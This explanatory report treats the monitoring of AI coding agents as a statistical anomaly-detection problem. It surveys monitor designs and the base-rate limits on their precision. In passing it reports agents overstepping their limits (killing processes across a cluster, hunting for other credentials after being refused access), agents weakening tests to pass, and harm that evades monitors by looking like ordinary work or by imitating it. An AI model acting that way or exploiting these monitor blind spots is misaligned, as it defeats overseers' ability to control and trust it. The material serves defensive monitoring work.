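# Monitoring deployed AI agents as a streaming anomaly detection problem

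## Agent activity as a stream to be monitored

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, editing files or calling other software. A trajectory is the full record of one agent's actions and observations on one task. A monitor is a separate system that reads this activity while the agent works and decides whether to raise an alarm. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) treats such monitoring as one part of oversight, alongside auditing a model before deployment and investigating incidents afterwards.

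Until recently, the monitor was often the user, who was prompted to approve each risky command from a coding agent and usually did. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated monitor now makes that decision by default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the human figure may be too low because the testers were not working on their own code, but the gap is still wide.

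The statistical problem long predates AI agents. Factory engineers used control charts, which plot a measurement from a production line against limits computed from past output, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for inspecting output continuously. Computer security researchers later built intrusion detectors, which compare activity on a machine or network with known attacks or with a model of ordinary use. Machine-learning researchers look for anomalies in time series such as web traffic and temperatures. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that trustworthy deployment of language models is a problem of statistical process control, as quality engineers call their field.

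Unlike a production line, an agent might try to fool its inspector. AI control refers to safety measures meant to work even if the AI is trying to misbehave. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for research on systems that may undermine attempts to control them. They also want monitoring to run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports.

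Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor, itself a language model, that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands and requests the agent issues. Engineers remove the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve something. They also remove what the tools return, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic tuned the monitor on overeager agents and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples. Examples of an agent deliberately hiding something are harder to find.

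Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding agents. Each agent does ten tasks a day, and each task produces a trajectory of 100 actions. That makes 100,000 trajectories and 10 million actions a day, or about 116 actions a second. Suppose also that one trajectory a day is harmful, such as an agent copying customer data to an outside server. This rate is chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

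### From activity to numbers

A monitor starts from a log of the agent's activity. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the log contains user messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers record more, including the parameters of each call and the plans the agent rejected. Detectors can also use data from inside the model. MindGuard, reviewed in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), reads attention weights, the internal numbers that govern which parts of a text a model draws on. A company that rents its model from a developer usually cannot see these weights. Xie advises building on the observable record first and treating internals as an optional refinement.

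A monitor can score an agent's activity using only its tool calls. It treats a trajectory as a sequence (read, edit, test, edit, test, commit) and counts how often each kind of call followed each other kind in past work. These counts are the baseline, the monitor's model of normal behaviour. The monitor can then score a pair of calls as the negative logarithm of its frequency. If an upload to an outside address followed a file read once in 10,000 times, that pair scores 4 in base ten, while common pairs score near zero. The result is an anomaly score, which measures how far a piece of activity departs from the baseline.

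*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a richer version that turns each step of an agent's work into 43 numbers. Thirty-two encode the text of the step, four summarise the model's uncertainty about the words it produced, and seven record details such as the type of action, how long it took and whether it returned an error. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers. The monitor measures the prediction error relative to its usual size and keeps a running total so that small errors can add up.

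The other common source of scores is a judging model, a language model that reads the activity and returns a verdict or a rating. It can assess things that counts can't capture, such as whether "clean up the PR" gives permission to overwrite a project's history. But it requires a model call for each judgment, and it misses some kinds of failure. Dubey tested one judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts. It caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It found every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content had entered the agent's context. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-content cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a current judge would presumably do better. The failures were also mostly malfunctions that Dubey had injected, so the results provide little evidence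 about how well a judge would detect an agent that means to deceive.

### Action, trajectory, agent or fleet

Designing a monitor requires deciding what to score. Claude Code's monitor scores single actions, so it can block a command before it runs. However, this approach can miss harm that no single action causes by itself. Bengio and colleagues quote a warning from OpenAI that incidents might result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* similarly distinguishes rules that need only the current call from rules that need the history, such as one that checks a payee against data from earlier in the trace. Some of the rules that need the history also limit how far back the earlier event may be.

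Scoring whole trajectories makes it possible to detect how steps combine, which is why Xie recommends the interaction trajectory as the basic unit. However, a trajectory can't be scored as a whole until the agent has finished. A monitor can also follow one agent across many tasks, which makes sense when the agent keeps a memory between sessions, because what it picks up in one session may affect what it does in a later one.

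The largest unit to monitor is the whole fleet. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, put the same set of questions to every agent at regular intervals, measure how the group's answers differ from one time to another, and reduce the result to one number for each time. An alarm is raised when that number is more than a set number of standard deviations from its past average. This kind of chart could reveal a shift too small to detect in any one agent. It would be poor at finding the one bad trajectory in the 10,000-agent company, because that trajectory is a hundred-thousandth of the day's work and would hardly move a fleet-wide average.

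Designers can combine units of analysis, such as sessions and tool calls. The service described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* runs lightweight statistical detectors over all traffic, sends the sessions they flag to a more compute-intensive analysis, and then examines individual tool calls.

### Deciding before the record is complete

A monitor working on a stream has no future data, so its score after action *t* can depend only on actions 1 to *t* and on whatever it learned beforehand. Research methods easily break this rule. Helm and colleagues point out that their summary number, as defined, comes from a fit to all moments at once, so its value at any moment depends on later observations. Using it live would require holding the fit fixed.

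Memory is also limited, usually by the computation needed to reread past actions rather than by storage. A judging model that rereads the whole trajectory at every new action reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 actions for a task of 100, about fifty times as many as one that reads each action once, though reusing earlier computation saves part of this work. Many monitors therefore carry forward a short summary, such as Dubey's running totals or Claude Code's count of blocked actions. Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

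The monitor itself also adds delay. Dubey's monitor and the software that feeds it need a little under a millisecond per step, so checking 10 million actions a day would take about two and a half hours of processor time. If a judging model took one second per action, the company would need to run about 116 copies around the clock. Lighter models can reduce this time. The small neural network in *Trajectory Guard* (2026), for example, runs more than 17 times faster than the judging models used as its baselines.

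A monitor's speed matters most when the agent must wait for its result before continuing. In *TrajAD* (2026), an anomaly at step *t* halts the agent before step *t* + 1, and the agent can then return to the faulty step instead of starting over. Google Cloud's service reads logs separately from the running agent, so it does not slow the agent down, but an alarm may arrive after the action has taken effect. A late alarm is usually tolerable for a bad edit, because someone can undo it, but an agent cannot retrieve customer data it has sent to a stranger's server.

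### Alarms and errors

The monitor raises an alarm at the first *t* for which $W_t > b$, where $W_t$ is the score after *t* actions and *b* is a threshold. Dubey sets *b* by scoring a batch of healthy runs, recording the highest score each one reaches, and choosing *b* so that only a set share of those highest scores exceed it. With a share of 5% and 200 healthy runs, ten would set off the alarm.

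Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Suppose that a company tests a monitor on 1,000 trajectories whose true nature it knows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all monitored units that are harmful, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate, also called recall or power, is the share of harmful units that trigger an alarm, 80 of 100, or 80%. Some authors report its complement, the false-negative rate, here 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless units that trigger an alarm, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by harmful units, 80 of 125, or 64%.

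Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Claude Code's two-stage monitor shows how large this tradeoff can be. The first stage, a quick filter told to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After the second stage reasoned through the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The false-alarm figure is fairly reliable because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

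These figures are not enough to calculate precision, because Anthropic collected the dangerous and ordinary actions separately. Precision depends on the base rate and falls steeply when harm is rare. The base rate is one in 100,000 trajectories in the 10,000-agent company, compared with one in ten in the table.

Error rates also depend on the unit being monitored, so a false alarm rate that is small per action can be large per trajectory. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the chances are independent, a harmless trajectory of 100 actions has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.996<sup>100</sup>) of at least one false alarm. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the share of trajectories affected.

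### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) credits Chandola and colleagues with the usual classification of anomalies into three kinds. Anthropic's accounts of what its agents have tried include an example of each.

A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from the rest of the data. For example, one agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The number of pods targeted was enough on its own to identify the command as a point anomaly. The agent also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models.

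A contextual anomaly is an observation that is abnormal only in the context where it occurs. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of 35 °C in Germany, which is ordinary in summer but bizarre in winter. Similarly, a coding agent may routinely upload code to the team's private repository, but the same upload to a public repository may be a leak. The two commands can look identical, so Anthropic had to add a check to its monitor for whether the destination is public.

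In a collective anomaly, the observations are abnormal as a group even though each one would pass alone. For example, after an authentication error, one agent began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. Coding agents routinely open configuration files, but opening one after another right after being refused access is abnormal, and a monitor can detect this only if it remembers earlier actions.

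*Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* warns that methods that find point anomalies can miss the other two kinds altogether. Knowing the kind of anomaly is not enough to choose a method, because in *MSAD* (2025) the most accurate detector differed even between time series with the same kind. The choice of unit can help because it partly determines which kind the monitor has to detect. If the monitor counts the configuration files opened per trajectory, the credential search changes from a collective anomaly among actions to a point anomaly among trajectories, with a count far above the others. The count would be just as high if the user had asked the agent to find every stored password, since an anomaly score measures how unusual the activity is, not whether it is harmful.

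## Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

An alarm on unusual activity helps against misconduct only if unusual activity is often harmful. The argument that it is rests on three premises:

- Harmful behaviour is rare.
- Harmful behaviour looks different from normal behaviour in whatever the monitor measures.
- The monitor can learn normal behaviour well enough that harmless work seldom falls outside its baseline.

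According to *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025), researchers in fields as different as financial fraud and medical data quality also assume that anomalies are rare and different from the rest of the data, although each field defines them in its own way.

Rare harm makes a baseline easier to learn, because a company can build one from raw logs if they contain almost no misconduct. But the rarer the harm, the more of the harmless behaviour the baseline has to cover. In the 10,000-agent company, one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful. If the baseline excludes one harmless trajectory in 1,000, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful trajectory.

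### Denning's intrusion-detection model

Dorothy Denning brought this argument into computer security in 1987 with *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, writing that "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". The model keeps a statistical profile of each user and program, such as how often someone logs in and how much processor time a program takes, and compares new activity with it. A break-in might show up as a burst of failed passwords, and an employee leaking documents might log in at odd hours. One of the tests Denning proposed flags an event if it rarely follows the event before it, which is the same idea as scoring pairs of tool calls.

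This approach is attractive because nobody has to know the attacker's method in advance. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, applied it to individual programs. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They recorded the calls that several common UNIX programs made in normal use, and found that short sequences of calls were enough to distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour. Detectors that learn sequences of tool calls build closely on this work.

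Denning left open whether a detector could distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies, and whether it would catch most intrusions. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, complained that the field had still not addressed either question nineteen years later. They also pointed out that researchers often conclude that anomalies are attacks because attacks are anomalous, which does not follow.

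### Where the premises fail for agents

Suppose an employee leaves the company and a colleague asks an agent to replace every password that person knew. The agent opens forty configuration files and calls a password tool that no agent has used before. Almost every step gets a high anomaly score, even though nothing is wrong. More training data would help only partly, because people keep giving agents new kinds of work.

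New but harmless behaviour can be common. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) studied 370 million emails at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, looking for spear-phishing, which uses deceptive messages written for a particular target. About 1.35 million of the emails came from an address that the named sender had never used before. The researchers knew of only 19 spear-phishing campaigns in which someone had clicked the link. Anomalies in network traffic can also be harmless. Gates and Taylor cite a study that found eight kinds of anomaly, four of them legitimate, and an older study that traced its anomalies to causes such as a faulty machine and a graduate student's project.

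Harm can also come through ordinary tool calls. An agent asked to fix a login bug reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and commits the change. If the edit also lets an outsider log in without a password, the sequence of calls is the same as for an honest fix. A baseline built from call sequences therefore cannot detect the harmful edit, however much data it learns from, but a monitor that reads the code might.

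Whether harmful behaviour looks different from normal behaviour therefore depends on what the monitor records. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that records whether each argument of a tool call came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one. Sending an email is routine for many agents, but sending it to an address found on an untrusted web page may not be. This defence would probably not help with the login bug, since the agent wrote the harmful code itself. Some harm may not reach the log. *AgentSpy* (2026) watches execution from outside the agent's process because a trajectory may omit what the agent's helper scripts do. Harm is even harder to detect when an agent deliberately imitates normal work.

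Misconduct may also be common. Gates and Taylor describe one arbitrarily chosen day at the Berkeley laboratory, when 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of its addresses, making about 8 million connection attempts. That was more than double the number of successful incoming connections, so attacks were the norm if scanning counts as an attack. Gates and Taylor suggest using anomaly detection to pick out the legitimate traffic instead.

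A monitor that scores coding agents' behaviour by its rarity could rate an honest admission of failure as more anomalous than weakening a test. Suppose that the agents in a company's logs respond to 30% of failed tests by weakening the test instead of fixing the code, and to only 1% by telling the user they can't fix the code. If a monitor trained on those logs uses the negative base-10 logarithm of frequency as its anomaly score, weakening the test scores about 0.5 and the admission scores 2.

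The obvious remedy, building the baseline only from trajectories that someone has checked, is laborious. According to Gates and Taylor, the developers of one detector had to screen a great deal of live network traffic to remove scans and probes before training on it. The checker must also recognise the misconduct, and someone who can recognise it can often write a rule against it.

### Baselines, signatures and classifiers

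Signature detection checks activity against rules that describe known harmful behaviour, such as a command that uploads a private key. Another option is to train a classifier on labelled examples of harmful and harmless activity.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detection | A description of each harm | Harm that fits a description | New harms and variants outside the descriptions |
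| Trained classifier | Labelled harmful and harmless examples | Variants that resemble the harmful examples | Harm unlike any example |
| Anomaly detection | Records of normal behaviour | Unfamiliar harm that departs from the baseline | Harm that resembles normal work or is already in the baseline |

Signatures are precise, but they only catch attacks that match a rule. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), signature systems fail entirely against novel variants, while anomaly detectors can catch attacks nobody has seen before but raise more false alarms. Signatures are also easier to maintain. When a new attack appears, an engineer adds a rule, whereas an anomaly detector may need retraining when normal behaviour changes. An alarm from a rule also comes with an explanation, because the rule specifies what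 is forbidden.

A classifier needs enough examples of harm to learn from. Vern Paxson, a network-security researcher who worked on the spear-phishing study, writes in a post for the security company Corelight that the team had 370 million harmless examples and fewer than 20 harmful ones. With so few harmful examples, a classifier tends to learn accidental details, such as the names in those particular emails. Developers can generate synthetic attacks instead, but this doesn't guarantee a usable detector. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a classifier of agent activity that was trained on 35,000 synthetic records and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

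Another approach is to list what an agent may do and forbid everything else. *Agent-Sentry* blocks any action that is inconsistent with known legitimate executions. This is anomaly detection with a very strict threshold. It can stop an attack that no rule describes, but it can also stop a legitimate task that the recorded executions don't cover, such as the password replacement.

### Outside the closed world

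In 2010 Paxson and Robin Sommer, another network-security researcher, asked why anomaly detectors were rarely used in operation despite their popularity in research. *Outside the Closed World* argues that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding new things. For example, an online shop's recommendation system looks for products that resemble a customer's past purchases, and a spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector, however, usually has examples only of normal activity and must treat everything else as suspect.

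That works in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal. On a live network, new software and new users keep producing harmless activity that no earlier record contains. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning might be better suited to finding variants of known attacks than novel ones, even though finding novel attacks is the main reason to use anomaly detection.

Sommer and Paxson's other central objection is that an alarm leaves a "semantic gap", their term for the distance between an anomaly and a report that someone can act on. For example, a detector might output "This trajectory scored 7.2" when a usable report would be "The agent sent the customer list to an address the user never mentioned". Someone who receives only the score has to work out what happened, whether it was harmful and what to do about it.

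Better statistics cannot close this gap completely, because harm depends partly on policy. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site might forbid and a university might consider normal. Likewise, one company may let its agents delete test databases freely while another requires approval, and a log of the deletions doesn't show which policy applies.

The criticism is old, but the gap between research results and real use persists. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reproduced typical experiments from a literature where near-perfect scores are common, then made the testing conditions progressively more conservative. Detection was substantially worse than the published benchmark results suggest.

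Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for anomaly detection, and recommended a narrow target and a clear account of what the detector responds to. Paxson's later work with Ho and colleagues on spear phishing shows what this approach can achieve. Their detector examines only emails whose links someone has clicked. For each click, it computes a few features, such as how many times employees had visited the linked site before and on how many earlier days the sender's name had appeared with that email address. It then scores each click by counting the other clicks that are no more suspicious on any feature.

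This scoring method builds in knowledge about attacks. It treats a site with very few earlier visits as more suspicious than one with an unusually large number, even though both are statistical outliers. With an allowance of ten alarms a day, the detector found 17 of the 19 campaigns. Three standard anomaly detectors, given the same features and allowance, found only three or four. They raised alarms about harmless oddities, such as remote employees logging in from cities where few colleagues lived. The semantic gap was also small, because an analyst could usually dismiss a false alarm after glancing at the subject line and sender.

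The detector succeeded because the researchers gave up some generality. They chose features to match one kind of attack, so it would be no use against, say, an employee copying files. Gates and Taylor had similarly recommended deciding which malicious activities to look for, then asking which of their characteristics might appear anomalous.

There are two more reasons to be optimistic about monitoring agents. Some agents do a single job with a fixed workflow, so their normal behaviour is far more regular than internet traffic. Agent activity is also mostly text and named tool calls, which a language model can interpret and explain. TraceAegis uses both properties.

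### TraceAegis: learning a workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives its detection rules from records of normal tool calls, because writing rules by hand takes a lot of work and still leaves gaps. The detector needs the order of the calls and each tool's inputs and outputs, which a company can collect at the gateway between the agent and its tools. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

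One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It calls a tool that lists symptom keywords, then one that recommends departments, then a separate tool for each department to fetch instructions for the visit. A patient with ankle pain and low mood might get orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse.

To handle such variations, TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels. A tool that always comes earlier goes on a higher level, while tools that appear in either order share a level. It then splits each trajectory into units with one tool from each level. The patient's trajectory becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. With 18 departments, the baseline therefore has to contain only 18 units instead of the 306 ordered ways to visit two departments.

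A language model then turns each unit into a rule. One trajectory might yield "knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and another "arm pain leads to orthopaedics", and the model merges these into a rule covering both. TraceAegis first checks whether each unit of a new trajectory has occurred before, and flags the trajectory if any has not. If they all have, a language model checks whether the conditions match the rules. For example, sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry raises an alarm even though the order of calls is normal.

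Liu and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal trajectories and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal trajectories contained new, malicious sequences of calls, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a request for a service to the equipment division. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging trajectories without it. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The last column shows how many of the purchasing agent's 150 trajectories with a familiar sequence but the wrong content each detector caught.

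| Detector | F1, hospital | F1, purchasing | Familiar sequence, wrong content (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B alone | 0.67 | 0.51 | 40 |
| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 0.87 | 0.65 | 13 |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.85 | 0.84 | 84 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 130 |

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences with every model tested. Harm done through ordinary calls was harder to detect, and the results depended heavily on the language model. Without splitting trajectories into units, F1 on the hospital agent fell from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3, worse than the model alone, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments. With the two best models, the published figures imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% to 8% of normal trajectories.

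Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. Testers tampered with the agent's workflow, for example by hiding instructions in a configuration file so that it wrote its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 changes. This is encouraging evidence from a production system, but Liu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for this test.

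All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, whereas a general coding agent may read, edit and test in almost any order. The procedure would put most of that agent's tools on a single level, leaving little order to check. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* also objects that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. If misconduct gets into the training records, its sequence of calls counts as normal until someone rebuilds the baseline, because new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them.

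### Trajectory Guard: comparing a plan with its task

*Trajectory Guard* reports that its developer first tried three standard anomaly detectors. The developer used a ready-made embedding model to turn each step of a trajectory into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The developer then averaged the lists for each trajectory and gave the averages to the detectors.

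The best of the three, a variational autoencoder, reached an F1 of 0.69. The other two, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, reached 0.55 and 0.53. About 45.5% of the test trajectories were anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.63, which is higher than the two weaker detectors and only 0.06 below the autoencoder. The two weaker detectors had precisions of 0.45 and 0.43, no better than flagging trajectories at random.

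Averaging the embeddings is a likely cause. In a ten-step trajectory, one bad step contributes only a tenth of the average, and averaging discards the order of the steps. The result therefore shows only that this simple way of using embeddings doesn't work, and they might still be useful for monitoring agents if used differently.

The developer next trained the embedding model to match tasks with their trajectories, which raised F1 to about 0.82 but still ignored order. The final design has two parts. One small network turns the task into 128 numbers. Another reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the original sequence from them. Training minimises

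$$L = L_{\text{match}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{reconstruct}}$$

The first term is small when a task's numbers lie closer to those of its own trajectory than to those of other tasks' trajectories, so a plan that doesn't suit its task should make it large. The second is small when the network reconstructs the steps accurately, so a plan with a garbled sequence should make it large. On validation data, matching alone gave an F1 of 0.82, reconstruction alone gave 0.75, and the combination gave 0.92.

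Comparing the trajectory with the task partly solves the problem of behaviour that is new but harmless. Opening forty configuration files looks unusual compared with past work, but may be appropriate if the agent was asked to replace every password. The comparison still depends on how well the network interprets the request, and the network learned which actions fit a task from only 5,752 good trajectories.

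On the main test, *Trajectory Guard* reached an F1 of 0.92, against 0.95 for the best judging model, Gemini Flash 1.5. It detected 91% of anomalies and, by the published figures, wrongly flagged about 5% of good trajectories. It also detected 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained normal trajectories, so these two results don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

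The anomalies in the main test came from GPT-5, which inserted one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. In one example, an agent looking up new music releases closes the music app halfway through. This is strange but hardly dangerous, so a high score mostly shows that the detector can spot steps that don't belong. The F1 score also fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more, because the network has to compress every trajectory into 128 numbers, whatever its length. The detector may do worse still on a 100-action coding task.

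There is little evidence on how well such detectors transfer to other agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven of them, including TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. Six had no reported test across benchmarks, and the other five had only a partial one.

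## False alarms when misconduct is rare

A monitor that looks accurate in testing can raise almost nothing but false alarms in deployment, because precision depends on how common harm is. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation. Let π be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A share π*d* of all trajectories are harmful and trigger an alarm, while a share (1 − π)*f* are harmless and trigger one anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

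$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The monitor tested earlier on 1,000 trajectories had a detection rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a precision of 64%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be only 0.016% at the 10,000-agent company, where the base rate is one in 100,000. It would raise about 6,250 false alarms for every true alarm.

The theorem is easier to use in terms of odds:

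$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The odds that an alarm is real equal the prior odds that a trajectory is harmful, multiplied by *d*/*f*. For the monitor above, *d*/*f* is 16. If one trajectory in 100,000 is harmful, *d*/*f* has to be about 100,000 for an alarm to be as likely real as false.

Published monitors fall far short of that. The first stage of Claude Code's monitor has a ratio of about 11, and the second multiplies it by about 19, for roughly 207 overall. At its final false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, the monitor would wrongly block 40,000 actions a day in the 10,000-agent company. That may be tolerable when the software does the blocking and the agent can try something else, but nobody could read that many alerts.

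*StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of rogue agents, reports that a judging model flagged 95.4% of rogue trajectories and 5.6% of the others, so it was 17 times as likely to flag a rogue trajectory as any other. Rogue trajectories made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the alarms were real. *StepShield* describes this base rate as realistic, but if one trajectory in 100,000 were rogue, only about one alarm in 5,900 would be real. A pattern-matching detector in the same test caught 86% of rogue trajectories but also flagged 78% of the rest. Its precision was 8.9%, barely better than the 8.1% from flagging everything.

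*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* measured the effect of the base rate. In the eleven evaluations it audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector trained for the paper had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a random attack higher than a random harmless trajectory 87.9% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every attack it caught. These figures imply that the detector was about four times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless session, so its precision would be about 80% if half the sessions were attacks and 0.4% if one in 1,000 were.

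The false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless work the agents do. When the researchers varied only the share of deliberately difficult harmless cases, the detector's precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A false-alarm rate measured on one company's tasks may therefore be wrong for another's.

### Axelsson's calculation

People often neglect the base rate when they interpret a test result, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

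Axelsson (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users that generates a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records would reflect an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

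| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, but raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold makes nearly every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

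To count alarms, Axelsson grouped a day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so that each intrusion fills one event. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 then produces one false alarm a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 a day, alongside at most two real alarms. One security officer could perhaps look into all 100, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop taking them seriously.

Axelsson then compared the required rate with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. The best signature-based detector in a large US military evaluation came close to the required rate, but he suspected that this test was too easy, because the attacks changed between training and testing while the background traffic apparently did not.

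Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate in this calculation is an assumption. He also pointed out that some intruders, such as someone using a stolen account, would probably leave traces in many more than ten records. A detector that combined those traces would have more evidence than the calculation assumes.

### False alarms in the 10,000-agent company

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company gets about 100 false alarms a day. If the monitor detects 90% of harmful trajectories, it also raises an average of 0.9 real alarms a day, so its precision is 0.9 / 100.9, or about 0.9%. Detecting every harmful trajectory would raise precision only to about 1%.

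For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as rare as real ones, at 0.9 a day. That requires a false-alarm rate of 0.9 / 99,999, or about nine in a million. For 90% of them to be real, the rate would have to be about one in a million.

However, the company doesn't know its base rate, and precision depends heavily on it. The table shows precision for a monitor that detects 90% of harm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision, 1 harmful a day | Precision, 10 harmful a day | Precision, 100 harmful a day |
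|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 47% | 90% | 99% |

A monitor can therefore be useful for common, minor misconduct, such as weakening a test, and still be nearly useless for rare, serious misconduct. A company that counts both as "harm" will get a reassuring average precision that hides this difference, so it should calculate precision separately for each kind of misconduct it wants to detect.

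Adding a second monitor to check the first one's alarms helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors were independent, both would flag only one harmless trajectory in a million. But a task like replacing a former employee's passwords looks suspicious to almost any monitor. If the second monitor also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the company would still get 50 false alarms a day.

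### Alerts at two and three standard deviations

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data, then issuing a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. The advice is about runaway costs rather than misconduct, and covers metrics such as the number of tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word) used per session.

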